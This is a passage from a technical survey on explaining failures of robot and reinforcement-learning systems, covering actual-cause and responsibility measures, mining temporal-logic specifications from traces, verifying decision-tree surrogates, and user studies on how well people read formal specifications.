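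Both measures of similarity are reasonable, but they give different verdicts on the same road network and journey. Parreaux and colleagues show that a computer can check a proposed cause efficiently under three common measures. They also study strategies in games, where an explanation lists the decisions that a losing player should change to win. Such an explanation is most useful if it changes the strategy no more than necessary, but for one natural measure of change, checking that the change is minimal is coNP-complete, another class of problems with no known fast method.

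### Sharing out responsibility

A definition of cause gives only a yes or no for each possible cause. Chockler and Halpern added a degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has responsibility 1, because one switched vote would have reversed the result. After an 11–0 win, five others would have to switch first, so each supporter has responsibility 1/6. Each of the three grants in Chockler's earlier example has responsibility 1/3.

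This measure looks only at the smallest set of changes and ignores how many such sets there are. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, takes all of them into account. If an engineer is given control of a system's states one at a time, in random order, until the engineer can prevent the failure, a state's Shapley value is the probability that it is the last one added.

*Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (Baier, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which controlling either of two states prevents the failure, while two other states prevent it only when controlled together. The Shapley shares are 5/12 for each state in the first pair and 1/12 for each in the second, and they add up to 1. A measure based on the smallest set of changes would give 1, 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Both measures rank the states in the same order here, but a state in the first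 pair counts five times as much as one in the second under the Shapley measure and twice as much under the other.

In a backward analysis, which explains one observed failure, each state on the failing run keeps the same next state as in that run unless the engineer controls it. In the delivery robot's counterexample to F goal, only "moving" has more than one possible next state, so it receives the full share of 1. The other counterexample, which repeats moving, near, stopped, gives the same result. The shares therefore cannot distinguish a navigation fault from a busy corridor, because they are assigned to states and not to the reasons for a choice.

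A forward analysis measures how much controlling each state would help to guarantee the property in general, without using the failing run. This is usually harder to compute than a backward analysis, which can be fast for safety properties if it assumes that states off the failing run would help to prevent the failure. Computing each state's share in the forward analysis is #P-complete, roughly as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle instead of finding one.

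Shares also depend on how an engineer divides up the system. Suppose any two of three components could have prevented a failure, so each has a share of 1/3. If the engineer treats two of them as a single module, that module could have prevented the failure alone and gets a share of 1, and the third component's share falls to zero. A share of zero therefore does not by itself show that a component was irrelevant. Baier, Klatt and colleagues prove results about when grouping is safe, and they use grouping with automatic refinement to find an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

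Even with a fixed division, the choice of measure can reflect a view about fairness. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, so his degree of responsibility is zero. Baier and colleagues describe a game-based measure that gives each child 1/2. They see some reason to prefer it because both children did the same thing with the same information.

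### Causes that raise a probability

Many systems involve chance, so removing a cause may make a failure less likely without preventing it. Probabilistic definitions of causation start from the idea that a cause C raises the probability of its effect E, so that P(E | C) > P(E | not C). They also require the cause to come before the effect, because whenever C raises the probability of E, E also raises the probability of C.

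Even then, a warning sign can pass the test. If a low battery turns on a robot's warning light and later makes the robot miss its delivery, the light raises the probability of a missed delivery without causing it, so covering the light would not prevent the failure. This may not matter for a monitor, because an operator can still act on the warning. Baier and colleagues describe a notion for monitoring in which failure must follow a warning with at least a chosen probability p, and a warning must precede almost every failure.

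In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) combine probabilities with the Halpern-Pearl approach, which lets them hold other facts fixed. In one example, a car must build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. In a small model, the car has a 0.345 probability of passing through a certain slow state and then failing, and a 0.15 probability of failing without passing through it. They conclude that the state is a cause. The car enters the state half the time, so its chance of failure is 69% if it does and 30% if it does not.

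Their conclusion is right in this case, but the comparison can mislead in others because it does not adjust for how often runs visit the state. Suppose 90% of runs visit a state and a fifth of these fail, while all the other runs fail. Then 18% of all runs visit the state and fail, and 10% fail without visiting it. The state would count as a cause of failure even though visiting it makes failure much less likely.

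Rafieioskouei and colleagues also applied their method to neural-network policies for the car and a simulated lunar lander. They ran each trained policy from several starting points, added noise, and recorded the possible steps and their probabilities in a Markov chain. The largest chain had 47,915 states. Merging similar states first, then separating them only where necessary, reduced the time to find a cause from 39 seconds to about 10. For a conventional aircraft controller, the same technique reduced one search from more than two and a half hours to under seven minutes.

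The causes the researchers found are conditions on position, speed and action, which an engineer can understand without knowing anything about the network. But they are causes in the chain, which contains only the situations the researchers sampled. The simulators were originally deterministic, and the researchers added noise with randomly drawn probabilities. Different noise could change which state counts as a cause, so an engineer would need realistic noise before relying on the result.

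Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start from interventions instead of a ready-made chain. They randomly disturb a policy's actions, measure the effect on total reward, and fit a simpler causal model that responds to the disturbances in roughly the same way. This tests the policy's behaviour more directly, but the resulting explanation is approximate, unlike a model-checking proof.

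### Explaining a crash without opening the network

Another option is to change the network's surroundings rather than the network. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, studied 32 crashes of a simulated car that a neural network steered around obstacles. For each crash, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would produce the same crash on an otherwise empty track. Two obstacles were typically enough on tracks with six, and three on tracks with fifteen.

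Elimelech and colleagues had to decide what counts as the same crash. In one case they removed an obstacle and the car still crashed, but into something else. If they had recorded only whether the car crashed, the removed obstacle would have seemed irrelevant to the original accident. They therefore grouped crashes by the obstacle that the car hit. They also excluded obstacles that the car's sensor had never detected, since these could not have influenced the car.

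The obvious search tries every combination of the obstacles that the car observed, so each extra obstacle doubles the number of combinations. On tracks with fifteen obstacles, this took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A faster method first removes obstacles at random to estimate which ones matter most, then tries those first. With 200 runs for the estimates, it needed a median of 399 runs and still found explanations of the smallest size. On tracks with six obstacles, the estimates took more runs than they saved, because trying every combination took only 64.

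Each of these explanations is a set of obstacles sufficient for a crash, but removing those obstacles would not necessarily have prevented it. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that obstacles whose removal would have prevented the crash may be better suited to explaining failures, and leave them for future work. Still, experiments of this kind can reveal what a proof did not show about the two warehouse controllers. A tester who removed the yellow stripes would learn, without reading any code, that controller B responds to them, but the tester would first have to think of the stripes.

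### Causes inside a network

To repair a network, an engineer may need to know which internal parts caused a failure. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (Ko, 2026) considers this problem for robot foundation models, large networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Any internal value can serve as a variable, because a computer can overwrite it and rerun the incident in a simulator. The definition of an actual cause therefore applies even if no one has named the network's parts.

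Ko describes a toy robot that drives at one metre per second towards a person two metres away. One component detects the person and should trigger the brake, but a second component, the suppressor, blocks it. A third component, the drive, speeds the robot up whenever it falls below its target speed. After 1.7 seconds, the robot comes within 0.3 metres of the person, which counts as a failure.

Switching off the suppressor for a single step produces full braking at that moment, which suggests that it caused the failure, but this delays the failure by only a tenth of a second. Switching it off permanently does not prevent the failure either, because the drive then works against the brake. The robot settles at half a metre per second and gets too close after 3.3 seconds. It stops in time only if the drive is also held idle, as it was in the original incident. The suppressor is therefore an actual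 cause, with the drive as its backup, and its degree of responsibility is 1/2.

This verdict is useful to the engineer because it shows that fixing the suppressor alone will not make the robot safe. But it depends on an artificial situation, a slow robot with an idle drive, which would never occur in normal operation because the drive always responds when the robot slows down. Ko accepts that a verdict becomes weaker as the hypothetical situation moves further from what the policy could really do. An engineer who rules out all unrealistic combinations would miss this cause, but allowing all of them might lead to blaming components for behaviour that the network never shows.

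The toy robot has three components, and Ko gave each a purpose. A real model can have millions of internal values, some of them unknown backups for others, and deciding whether something is an actual cause is intractable in general even when the full model is known. Even a correct answer might only be that a group of numbers caused the failure. An engineer could use that to attempt a repair, but it would mean little to anyone else until someone worked out what those numbers represent.

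It would also be hard to tell whether the answer was correct. In a hand-written program, an engineer can often confirm a diagnosis by finding the faulty line, but nobody knows in advance which components of a naturally trained network are at fault. Ko proposes planting known faults and backups in networks and checking whether a method finds them. This test would be of little use unless the planted faults resembled natural ones. Ko has not yet run experiments on real robot models.

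## Can a specification be read off a learned system's behaviour?

Instead of looking for causes inside a network, some researchers watch what the system does and search for a temporal-logic formula that describes it.

Reading a specification off a system's behaviour reverses the usual order of work. Engineers normally write the specification first, then either check the finished system against it or reward the system during training for satisfying it. Such a specification records what somebody wanted, and a system can satisfy it without having learned much of it. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) makes this point about policies trained on temporal-logic goals, and examines which clauses of the goal made a difference to the policy. In its running example, two paths across a frozen lake are equally successful, but a clause about resetting is vacuous for only one of them.

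Specification mining is the software engineering term for inferring a specification from behaviour. Only a specification inferred this way is meant to describe what a system learned. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, posed the problem for agents acting in an uncertain world, where the task is to find a formula that explains recordings of what an agent did.

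### From traces to a formula

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a robot that empties office wastebins into a container. The first step is to collect traces, which record at each moment whether the robot is in the office, in the hallway, in a wet area or at the container. The second is to label each trace as positive if the robot visits the office and then the container, or negative if it visits them in the opposite order.

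The last step is to search for a short formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. F(office ∧ F X container) works, since it requires the robot to visit the office and later the container. In two negative traces added later, the robot visits both places in the right order but crosses the wet area. The formula is true of these traces too, so it no longer separates the positive traces from the negative ones. Adding the condition G ¬wet ("never in the wet area") makes it separate them again.

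The labels determine what the formula describes. If a person labels runs as acceptable or unacceptable, the formula describes that person's requirements. To describe a learned system, researchers label its own runs as positive, and they need other runs as negatives. Neider and Roy (2025) explain in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that without negatives, the shortest formula that fits is "true". One remedy is to look for the most specific formula of a limited size. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead compare the agent with one that acts at random. They also distinguish what happened from what the agent expected to happen, because an agent on slippery ground may break a rule it was trying to follow.

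The formula must be short because a long enough one can always fit the examples. A program could build one by listing the first step at which each positive trace differs from each negative one, which would separate the examples perfectly without revealing any pattern. But finding the shortest formula is NP-hard even for small fragments of the logic, and researchers have tried three approaches.

| Approach | How it searches | What it guarantees |
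|---|---|---|
| Constraint solving | asks a logic solver whether any formula of size 1 fits, then size 2, and so on | the formula fits every trace, and no shorter one does |
| Enumerative search | builds formulas from smaller ones and tests each on the traces | the formula fits every trace, but may not be the shortest if the search skips some candidates |
| Neural inference | trains a network on the traces and reads a formula from its weights | usually nothing, but it copes with large sets of traces and wrong labels |

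Raha and colleagues' tool, Scarlet, skips some candidate formulas by concentrating on those that fix the order of events, which it then combines. On 256 sets of traces with a limit of 15 minutes each, a constraint-solving tool ran out of time on 85, a conventional enumerative tool on 36 and Scarlet on 13. The trade-off was that Scarlet's formula was longer than necessary on 20 of the 170 sets that all three tools solved.

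A search can find only patterns that its vocabulary can express. If nobody recorded the floor markings, no formula will mention them. The vocabulary can also lack timing. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) deals with runs that contain the same events in the same order and differ only in the delays between them, so telling them apart requires a logic with time bounds.

### Two formulas that fit the same traces

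Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to drive the delivery robot and records one run after training and, for contrast, one from before. The first two rows of the table show these runs.

| Run | Source | F stopped | G(near → X stopped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| moving, near, stopped, moving, goal | trained network | true | true |
| moving, near, moving, goal | untrained network | false | false |
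| moving, near, stopped, moving, near, moving, goal | not yet observed | true | false |
| moving, moving, goal | not yet observed | false | true |

Both formulas separate the recorded runs. A tool that returns the shortest formula will choose `F stopped`, "at some point the robot stops", which allows the robot to stop for the first person and drive on past the second. The engineer can test whether the robot does this by putting two people in its path in a simulator.

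Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, automate the choice of such tests. Their program keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels so far. It picks two, computes a trace on which they disagree, and asks a teacher for the label. Either label eliminates at least one of the two formulas. In one example, the teacher rejects a run in which a robot picks up objects twice before delivering. This eliminates a formula that only requires a delivery after each pickup, and leaves one that also forbids a second pickup before the delivery.

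In Roy and Huang's experiments, the program found all 36 target formulas whenever it compared every rival formula, choosing from up to 5.1 million candidates. After ten initial traces, it needed about six more labels on average if any sequence of events was possible, and between two and three in simulated environments. These results depend on the target being among the candidates, and Roy and Huang used the target's known size to set the size limit for candidates. The teacher that supplied the labels was a program that never made mistakes.

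Random testing was much less reliable. A reduced version of the search, which compared only a few rival formulas, often stopped at a wrong one. In the simulated environments, 60 random runs exposed only 3 of 135 such errors, and 300 runs exposed 21. The wrong formulas that went undetected disagreed with the right ones on at most 0.2% of random runs, a difference that still matters to an engineer concerned with rare failures.

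Sometimes no run can distinguish two formulas. In a simulated taxi, "the passenger is eventually delivered" and "the passenger is picked up and later delivered" agree on every possible run, because the taxi cannot deliver someone it has not picked up. The problem is more serious for the two warehouse controllers, because either robot's logs fit both "it stops near people" and "it stops near stripes" until someone changes the warehouse.

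### Comparing strategies on a frozen lake

A single trace is weaker evidence when chance plays a part, because a good strategy can still produce a bad trace. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025) therefore compare whole strategies in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*. They represent each strategy as a Markov chain, which gives the probability of every step the agent might take. Their formulas set a threshold on a probability. For example, P>0.76[G ¬hole] means "with probability above 0.76, the agent never falls into a hole".

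Their tool, PriTL, enumerates LTL formulas from the smallest upwards. For each formula, a model checker computes the probability that it holds under each strategy separately. If the lowest probability among the positive strategies exceeds the highest among the negative ones by more than 0.05, PriTL returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two. If a formula fails this test, PriTL can still combine it with others.

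The strategies came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent had to cross an 8 × 8 grid of slippery ice with two campsites, a and b, and several holes. Roy and colleagues trained ten strategies on each correct task and ten on each incomplete version of that task.

| Correct task | Incomplete task | Formula found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a | P>0.76[G ¬hole] | 1.8 s |
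| reach a and stay there, avoid holes | reach a, avoid holes | P>0.49[F G a] or P>0.49[G F a] | 4.9 s |
| reach both a and b, avoid holes | reach only one, avoid holes | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 s |

The first formula describes a difference between two groups of strategies, so it does not mention campsite a, which both groups learned to visit. It would therefore be a poor summary of either group. In the second row, PriTL found two formulas that fit the strategies equally well, "the agent eventually stays at a forever" and "the agent is at a again and again". Only the second would be true of an agent that kept leaving a and returning.

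The inferred formula can also change with the number of examples. For the task of visiting a and then b, PriTL compared successful strategies with less successful ones. With ten strategies in total, it returned P>0.97[F b], and with more, it returned P>0.94[F a] ∧ P>0.97[F b]. The second formula is more precise, but neither specifies the order of the visits, which the task required.

The formula PriTL returns holds for every positive chain and fails for every negative one. If a single probability formula within the limits on size and margin can separate them, PriTL returns one of minimal size, so a failed search shows that none exists within those limits. When Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets, PriTL found no formula once the parties shared more than five secrets. But the method needs a complete chain for each strategy, and the chains for each task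 in the frozen-lake experiments had only a few thousand states in total.

### Formulas from a neural network

In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026) infer an STL formula for robots with continuous movements by training a neural network, TLNET, whose weights correspond to parts of the formula. The formula has two halves, a task that the robot eventually completes and a constraint that it always respects. Both halves draw on a list of eight or ten facts that the researchers chose, such as whether the robot is at its goal. The weights also show which facts matter most.

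The positive examples were 500 runs of the trained policy, and the negative ones were 500 runs of a robot that acted at random. TLNET's formulas correctly classified between 87% and 99% of new runs on average for seven policies in three simulated environments.

These figures are weak evidence about the constraints. In a navigation task, TLNET's most common formula was "the robot eventually reaches the goal and never hits the chaser". An older method always returned only "the robot eventually reaches the goal", yet it classified 96% of runs correctly, against TLNET's 97%. Presumably a robot that moves at random seldom reaches the goal, so whether a run reaches it is usually enough to classify the run.

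Yuasa and colleagues also repeated the training ten times for each policy. The most common formula appeared in 60% to 100% of the repetitions, depending on the policy. For a robot arm that pushes a block, all ten repetitions produced the same formula, but it omitted the constraint that the gripper does not touch an obstacle, which the researchers had expected. They suspect that too few sampled runs contained such contact. Repeating the training does not reveal omissions that come from the data.

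### Verifying a surrogate

A mined formula usually captures one regularity. A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a decision tree or automaton, that imitates the whole policy. A model checker can often check the surrogate when the network is too complex. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, which repeatedly trains a decision tree on a growing collection of states, each labelled with the action the network chose, and keeps the best tree. Other researchers extract finite-state machines, which can also represent memory of earlier events.

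Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied this approach to teams of five to seven simulated drones that send each other messages. They trained a tree for each drone on 100,000 of the network's decisions. The usual measure of success is fidelity, which *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original choose the same action. Farooq and Iqbal measured 97.9% fidelity on new decisions. Trees that used raw observations instead of features the researchers designed reached only 78.2%. A model checker then found that 16 of 18 properties held. For example, the probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

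That verdict concerns a model built from the trees. If a tree and its network chose the same action in every state that the tree could reach, they would produce the same runs, and every temporal property true of the tree would be true of the network. If instead they disagree with probability ε at each step, the probability of at least one disagreement over T steps is at most Tε, so the network's probability of failure can exceed the tree's by at most Tε.

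With ε = 0.021 and the 200 steps in the drone model, Tε is 4.2 for a single drone. No probability exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. To keep the gap below half a percentage point, fidelity would have to be at least 99.9975%, and someone would have to prove this figure instead of estimating it from a sample. The bound assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement leads to a failure. Most disagreements are probably harmless, but the fidelity score does not show which ones.

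Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the original networks as well. The simulated safety probabilities were within 0.6 percentage points of the verified ones, which is good evidence for the situations they simulated, but not a proof. Their model also predicts neighbouring drones' behaviour from recorded runs, and they leave provably cautious bounds for future work.

A surrogate can agree closely with a system on recorded states and still behave differently once it is in control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a tree that imitates a network balancing a pole on a cart. The two models' actions correlated strongly on the same recorded states. But when the tree controlled the cart, it rapidly switched the direction of its pushes, while the network pushed smoothly.

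A proof about a surrogate can also apply to the network if the surrogate satisfies the property with enough margin. Suppose the surrogate is a tree that never commands a speed above 0.07 metres per second near a person, and the limit is 0.1. If a verifier proves that the network's command differs from the tree's by at most 0.02 in every state, the network never commands more than 0.09 near a person. For a property of a whole run, the engineer must also bound how far these differences can make the two runs diverge.

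Engineers can avoid the gap by deploying the tree in place of the network. For single agents, they can also build the Markov chain by querying the network for its action in each state. Farooq and Iqbal note that some existing tools do this.

Even a perfect surrogate might be too large to explain much. The drones' smaller trees had about 1,800 decision points each. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees always give the rules behind an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree.

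### Explaining one decision from samples

A narrower question is, for example, why a collision-avoidance system ordered a turn at a particular moment. Chiu, Le Ny and David (2024), in *Temporal Logic Explanations for Dynamic Decision Systems*, look for an STL property of the input signals that makes the observed decision very likely. Such a property might be "the other aircraft stayed within two kilometres for the last five seconds". They tested the method in simulation on a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

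The method treats the system as a black box, so it needs only inputs and outputs. It builds on "anchors", which are rules chosen so that the system makes the same decision on most randomly altered versions of an input that still satisfy the rule. To find a good rule, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, which extends promising candidates and tests them with more samples.

Such an explanation has a statistical guarantee. Suppose an engineer settles on a formula, draws 300 new input signals that satisfy it, and gets the same decision every time. A standard bound, which Roy and Huang also use, then gives 95% confidence that the decision would differ for at most ln(20)/300, or about 1%, of signals drawn in the same way. The signals must be new because a formula chosen for how well it fit the old ones may have fit them partly by luck.

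The 1% also depends on how the engineer draws the signals. If the samples rarely include two aircraft approaching head-on, the system could respond differently in most head-on encounters without affecting the figure much. A proof of local robustness would cover every permitted change to the input, however rare, but it would require access to the network's weights.

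## Do people understand a system better from its specification?

Researchers who infer formulas from a system's behaviour often justify the effort by saying that people can read the result. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) checked how many of them had tested this. The review searched a research database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of those 25 cited supporting research from the social sciences, and none of the 25 had anyone other than its authors try to interpret a specification.

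A formula can be hard to use even when all its symbols have definite meanings. Siu and colleagues reproduce a published formula that amounts to this: if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491, then the speed in direction y is at least 3.31 from time 473 to time 490, and otherwise y drops below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. A reader can understand each part of this sentence and still have little idea what the system will do.

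### Does this formula guarantee a win?

Siu and colleagues ran an experiment with 62 adults, most of whom had little or no background in formal methods. The participants judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without being caught by red agents, which never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting layout and an STL specification that limited the routes blue could take. Participants chose one of three answers:

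- **Valid:** every route that satisfies the specification wins the game.
- **Invalid, no plan:** no route can satisfy the specification.
- **Invalid, can lose:** at least one route satisfies the specification but loses.

For example, suppose a specification requires blue to reach the flag by step 10 and be home by step 20, but doesn't mention the red agent standing near the shortest path. Blue wins on some routes by going around the red agent, but runs into it on others. The correct answer is "invalid, can lose", but a reader who pictures only a sensible route will probably answer "valid".

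The specifications came as raw formulas, text or decision trees. The text version replaced the symbols with English words, gave each statement its own line and indented the nested parts. Some programs for inferring STL formulas produce decision trees. Participants first learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. They earned money for each correct answer.

On average they answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would score about 33%. However, half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would be expected to score about 50%.

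Participants leaned towards answering "valid". Most of their answers were right when the specification was valid and wrong when it allowed blue to lose, by a large margin in both cases. Wrongly accepting a specification is the more dangerous error, since people check a robot's specification mainly to notice when it permits something harmful. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning route, instead of considering every route the specification allowed.

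Participants preferred the text version, and several said it was closer to natural language, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main obstacle. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect on accuracy either, although it tended to fall slightly as the specifications grew more complex.

Participants who reported more familiarity with formal methods scored higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 most familiar. These 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. Their confidence would therefore have given a project manager little help in deciding which specifications needed a second look. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

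### Building examples before answering

If people go wrong because they imagine too few routes, it might help to make them construct some. Hurley and colleagues tested this idea, which they took from research on active learning in classrooms. Each of their 55 participants judged ten specifications for a similar game, in which Blue now had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

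A control group answered directly. Participants in the other two groups had to support their answers by drawing routes on the grid. They needed three routes that satisfied the specification and won to answer "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a program checked every route against the specification and rejected those that broke it. The other group received no such feedback.

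| Group | Correct answers (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| answered directly | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| drew routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| drew routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, and overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so participants who drew routes spent nearly twice as long on the task without a clear benefit.

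The routes help to explain why. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes did not satisfy the specification, so the participants who drew them had misread it or ignored part of it. But correct routes could mislead people too. When a specification was invalid, participants in this group who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the specification well enough to find three winning routes, and then concluded that it was valid, even though a single losing route that satisfied it would prove it invalid.

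One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. After ruling this out, the participant asked whether the robot could also fail by running out of time. This is much like how a model checker searches for a counterexample. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to look for such edge cases, and testing whether lawyers or compliance officers, who do this for a living, are better at the task than experts in formal methods.

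The first experiment offered three answers and the second offered two, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. The rise from 45% to 65% should therefore not be read as progress. If participants knew some answers and picked at random otherwise, a score of 45% with three options would mean that they knew about 18% of the answers, and 65% with two options would mean that they knew 30%. This calculation is crude, partly because the first group's guesses favoured "valid".

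The experiments differed in other ways. In the first, a participant who realised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit. The specifications in the second were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49. Hurley and colleagues also left out eight people who had clearly given up. They found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" may depend on the design of the task.

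### What trained readers get right

Earlier experiments, all with people who had some training, produced higher scores on some tasks. Several used Z, a specification language based on set theory. Siu and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer, who tested students in a course on specification and verification. The students were right 89% of the time about the meaning of symbols, 79% of the time about logical implications and 63% of the time about operations that the specification described incompletely. *Formal Specification Comprehension* (2014), their slides on the study, also reports no correlation between time and correctness for small specifications. This fits the result that drawing routes took people longer without making them clearly more accurate.

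In the 1990s, Rick Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in the specification language Z did not always reason logically about it. According to Siu and colleagues, the computer scientists fell back on habits from ordinary language. For example, they treated a case as relevant to a rule because both mentioned the same things, even when the rule did not apply. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

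*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) is the most detailed study of how well people understand temporal logic. It tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had all met linear temporal logic (LTL) before. Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The study began when two researchers attended a talk about robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed, although some of the audience knew the logic.

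| Participants | Errors from formula to English | Errors from English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |

Reading was easier than writing for every group. When people wrote formulas, the most common error was to leave out "always", which is the G in the delivery robot's rule, G(near → X stopped). Without the G, the formula applies only to the first state of the trace. The robot starts in "moving", not "near", so the shortened formula is true no matter what the robot does later, and a verifier would report success even if the robot never stopped for anyone.

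Many participants also wrongly thought that "p until q" could hold even if q never happened. About half of the 57 students made this mistake when they translated formulas into English, as did 9 of the 11 who thought aloud and two of the researchers. People with this misconception would overlook the flaw in requiring the delivery robot to stay "stopped until clear".

Greenman and colleagues also showed participants a formula and a single trace, and asked whether the trace satisfied the formula. Only 4 of the 116 answers from the researchers who took part showed evidence of a misconception, compared with 64 of the 513 answers from the 57 students. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that participants had more trouble when the trace did not satisfy the formula, much as their own participants had more trouble with invalid specifications.

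These results suggest that trained people can usually check one given behaviour against a formula. To judge whether a formula guarantees a win, they have to consider every behaviour the formula allows, including ones that nobody shows them.

### How far the two game experiments reach

Both experiments had few experts, with only 13 participants in the first and 7 in the second rating their familiarity with formal methods at 4 or 5 out of 5. Few participants probably had the combination of practice in logic and knowledge of the system that an engineer develops over years. Each experiment took place in a single session, whereas most of the studies that show strong benefits from active learning lasted a semester or longer. More practice might help considerably, but the weak effect of expertise in the first experiment and the experts' misplaced confidence give little reason to assume this without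 a test.

A defender of formal methods might also object that the task doesn't need a person, because the rules of the game are easy to write down and a program could check whether a specification guarantees a win. Hurley and colleagues accept that the winning conditions could be written as code, but use them as a stand-in for intentions that are harder to state exactly, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". They argue that people who struggle with a simple goal will probably do worse with a complicated one. This seems reasonable, although people may find it easier to imagine accidents on a road than losing moves in an unfamiliar game.

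Judging every possible consequence is also an unusually demanding test of understanding. A passer-by may only want to know why the delivery robot stopped, and an operator may only need to know which rule it was following. Neither experiment measured how well people can answer such questions from a specification.

Neither experiment compared specifications with a different kind of explanation, which is perhaps the most important gap. All three formats in the first experiment presented the same logical content, and no group received video clips of the agent, an ordinary description of its strategy or the weights of a neural network. The results are strong evidence against the claim that formal specifications are inherently easy to interpret, but they do not show that any other explanation would work better. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people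 generally performed very poorly, even when they reported more understanding and trust, so other kinds of explanation may have the same weakness.

Siu and colleagues recommend that researchers stop making the broad claim, and on this evidence they are right. More specific claims could still be true, for example that engineers with a year of practice can tell which of two specifications permits a collision. Siu and colleagues also propose asking people to choose between specifications, because this might avoid the tendency to answer "valid", and showing people example behaviours alongside a formula.

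### Explaining failures to engineers

When a property fails, a model checker can produce a counterexample. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023), researchers at Bosch and Humboldt University in Berlin, studied whether engineers could use these counterexamples. They first surveyed 41 automotive engineers at Bosch, who reported difficulty with formal notation and with finding inconsistent requirements. Most of the engineers still thought that formal verification could make systems safer.

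Thirteen engineers who knew formal methods compared the raw output of a model checker with an explained version. The explanation names the components and requirements that conflict, expresses the requirements in structured English, and highlights the relevant states and variables in the failing trace. Most of the engineers said the explanation helped them understand better and more quickly.

This comparison measured the engineers' opinions and had no separate control group. Opinions about clarity can be a poor guide to performance. In the capture-the-flag experiment, for example, participants preferred the text format but did not score better with it. The result is still encouraging, because the engineers might use such a tool at work and the comparison concerned the kind of problem they have to solve.

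Shorter counterexamples are not always easier to understand. Minimal counterexamples contain only what is needed to show the problem. *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* reports crowd-sourced experiments in which they helped people in some cases and harmed their reasoning in others. Tools that produce minimal counterexamples should therefore also be tested on readers.

### Asking an agent for examples

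A system can also use temporal logic internally to search for behaviour that a person wants to see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) does this for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its main example is an agent that drives a car on a simulated four-lane highway.

The system begins with recordings of the agent. For each frame, a program records which statements from a fixed list are true, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". A user then fills in drop-down menus that describe the start of a clip, its end and a condition on what happens in between. For example, a user might search for clips in which the car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The program translates the query into a version of LTL for finite traces, then turns the formula into an automaton that recognises matching clips. The program reads a recording forwards until it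 finds where a match ends, reads backwards to find where the match began, and then shows the user the clips.

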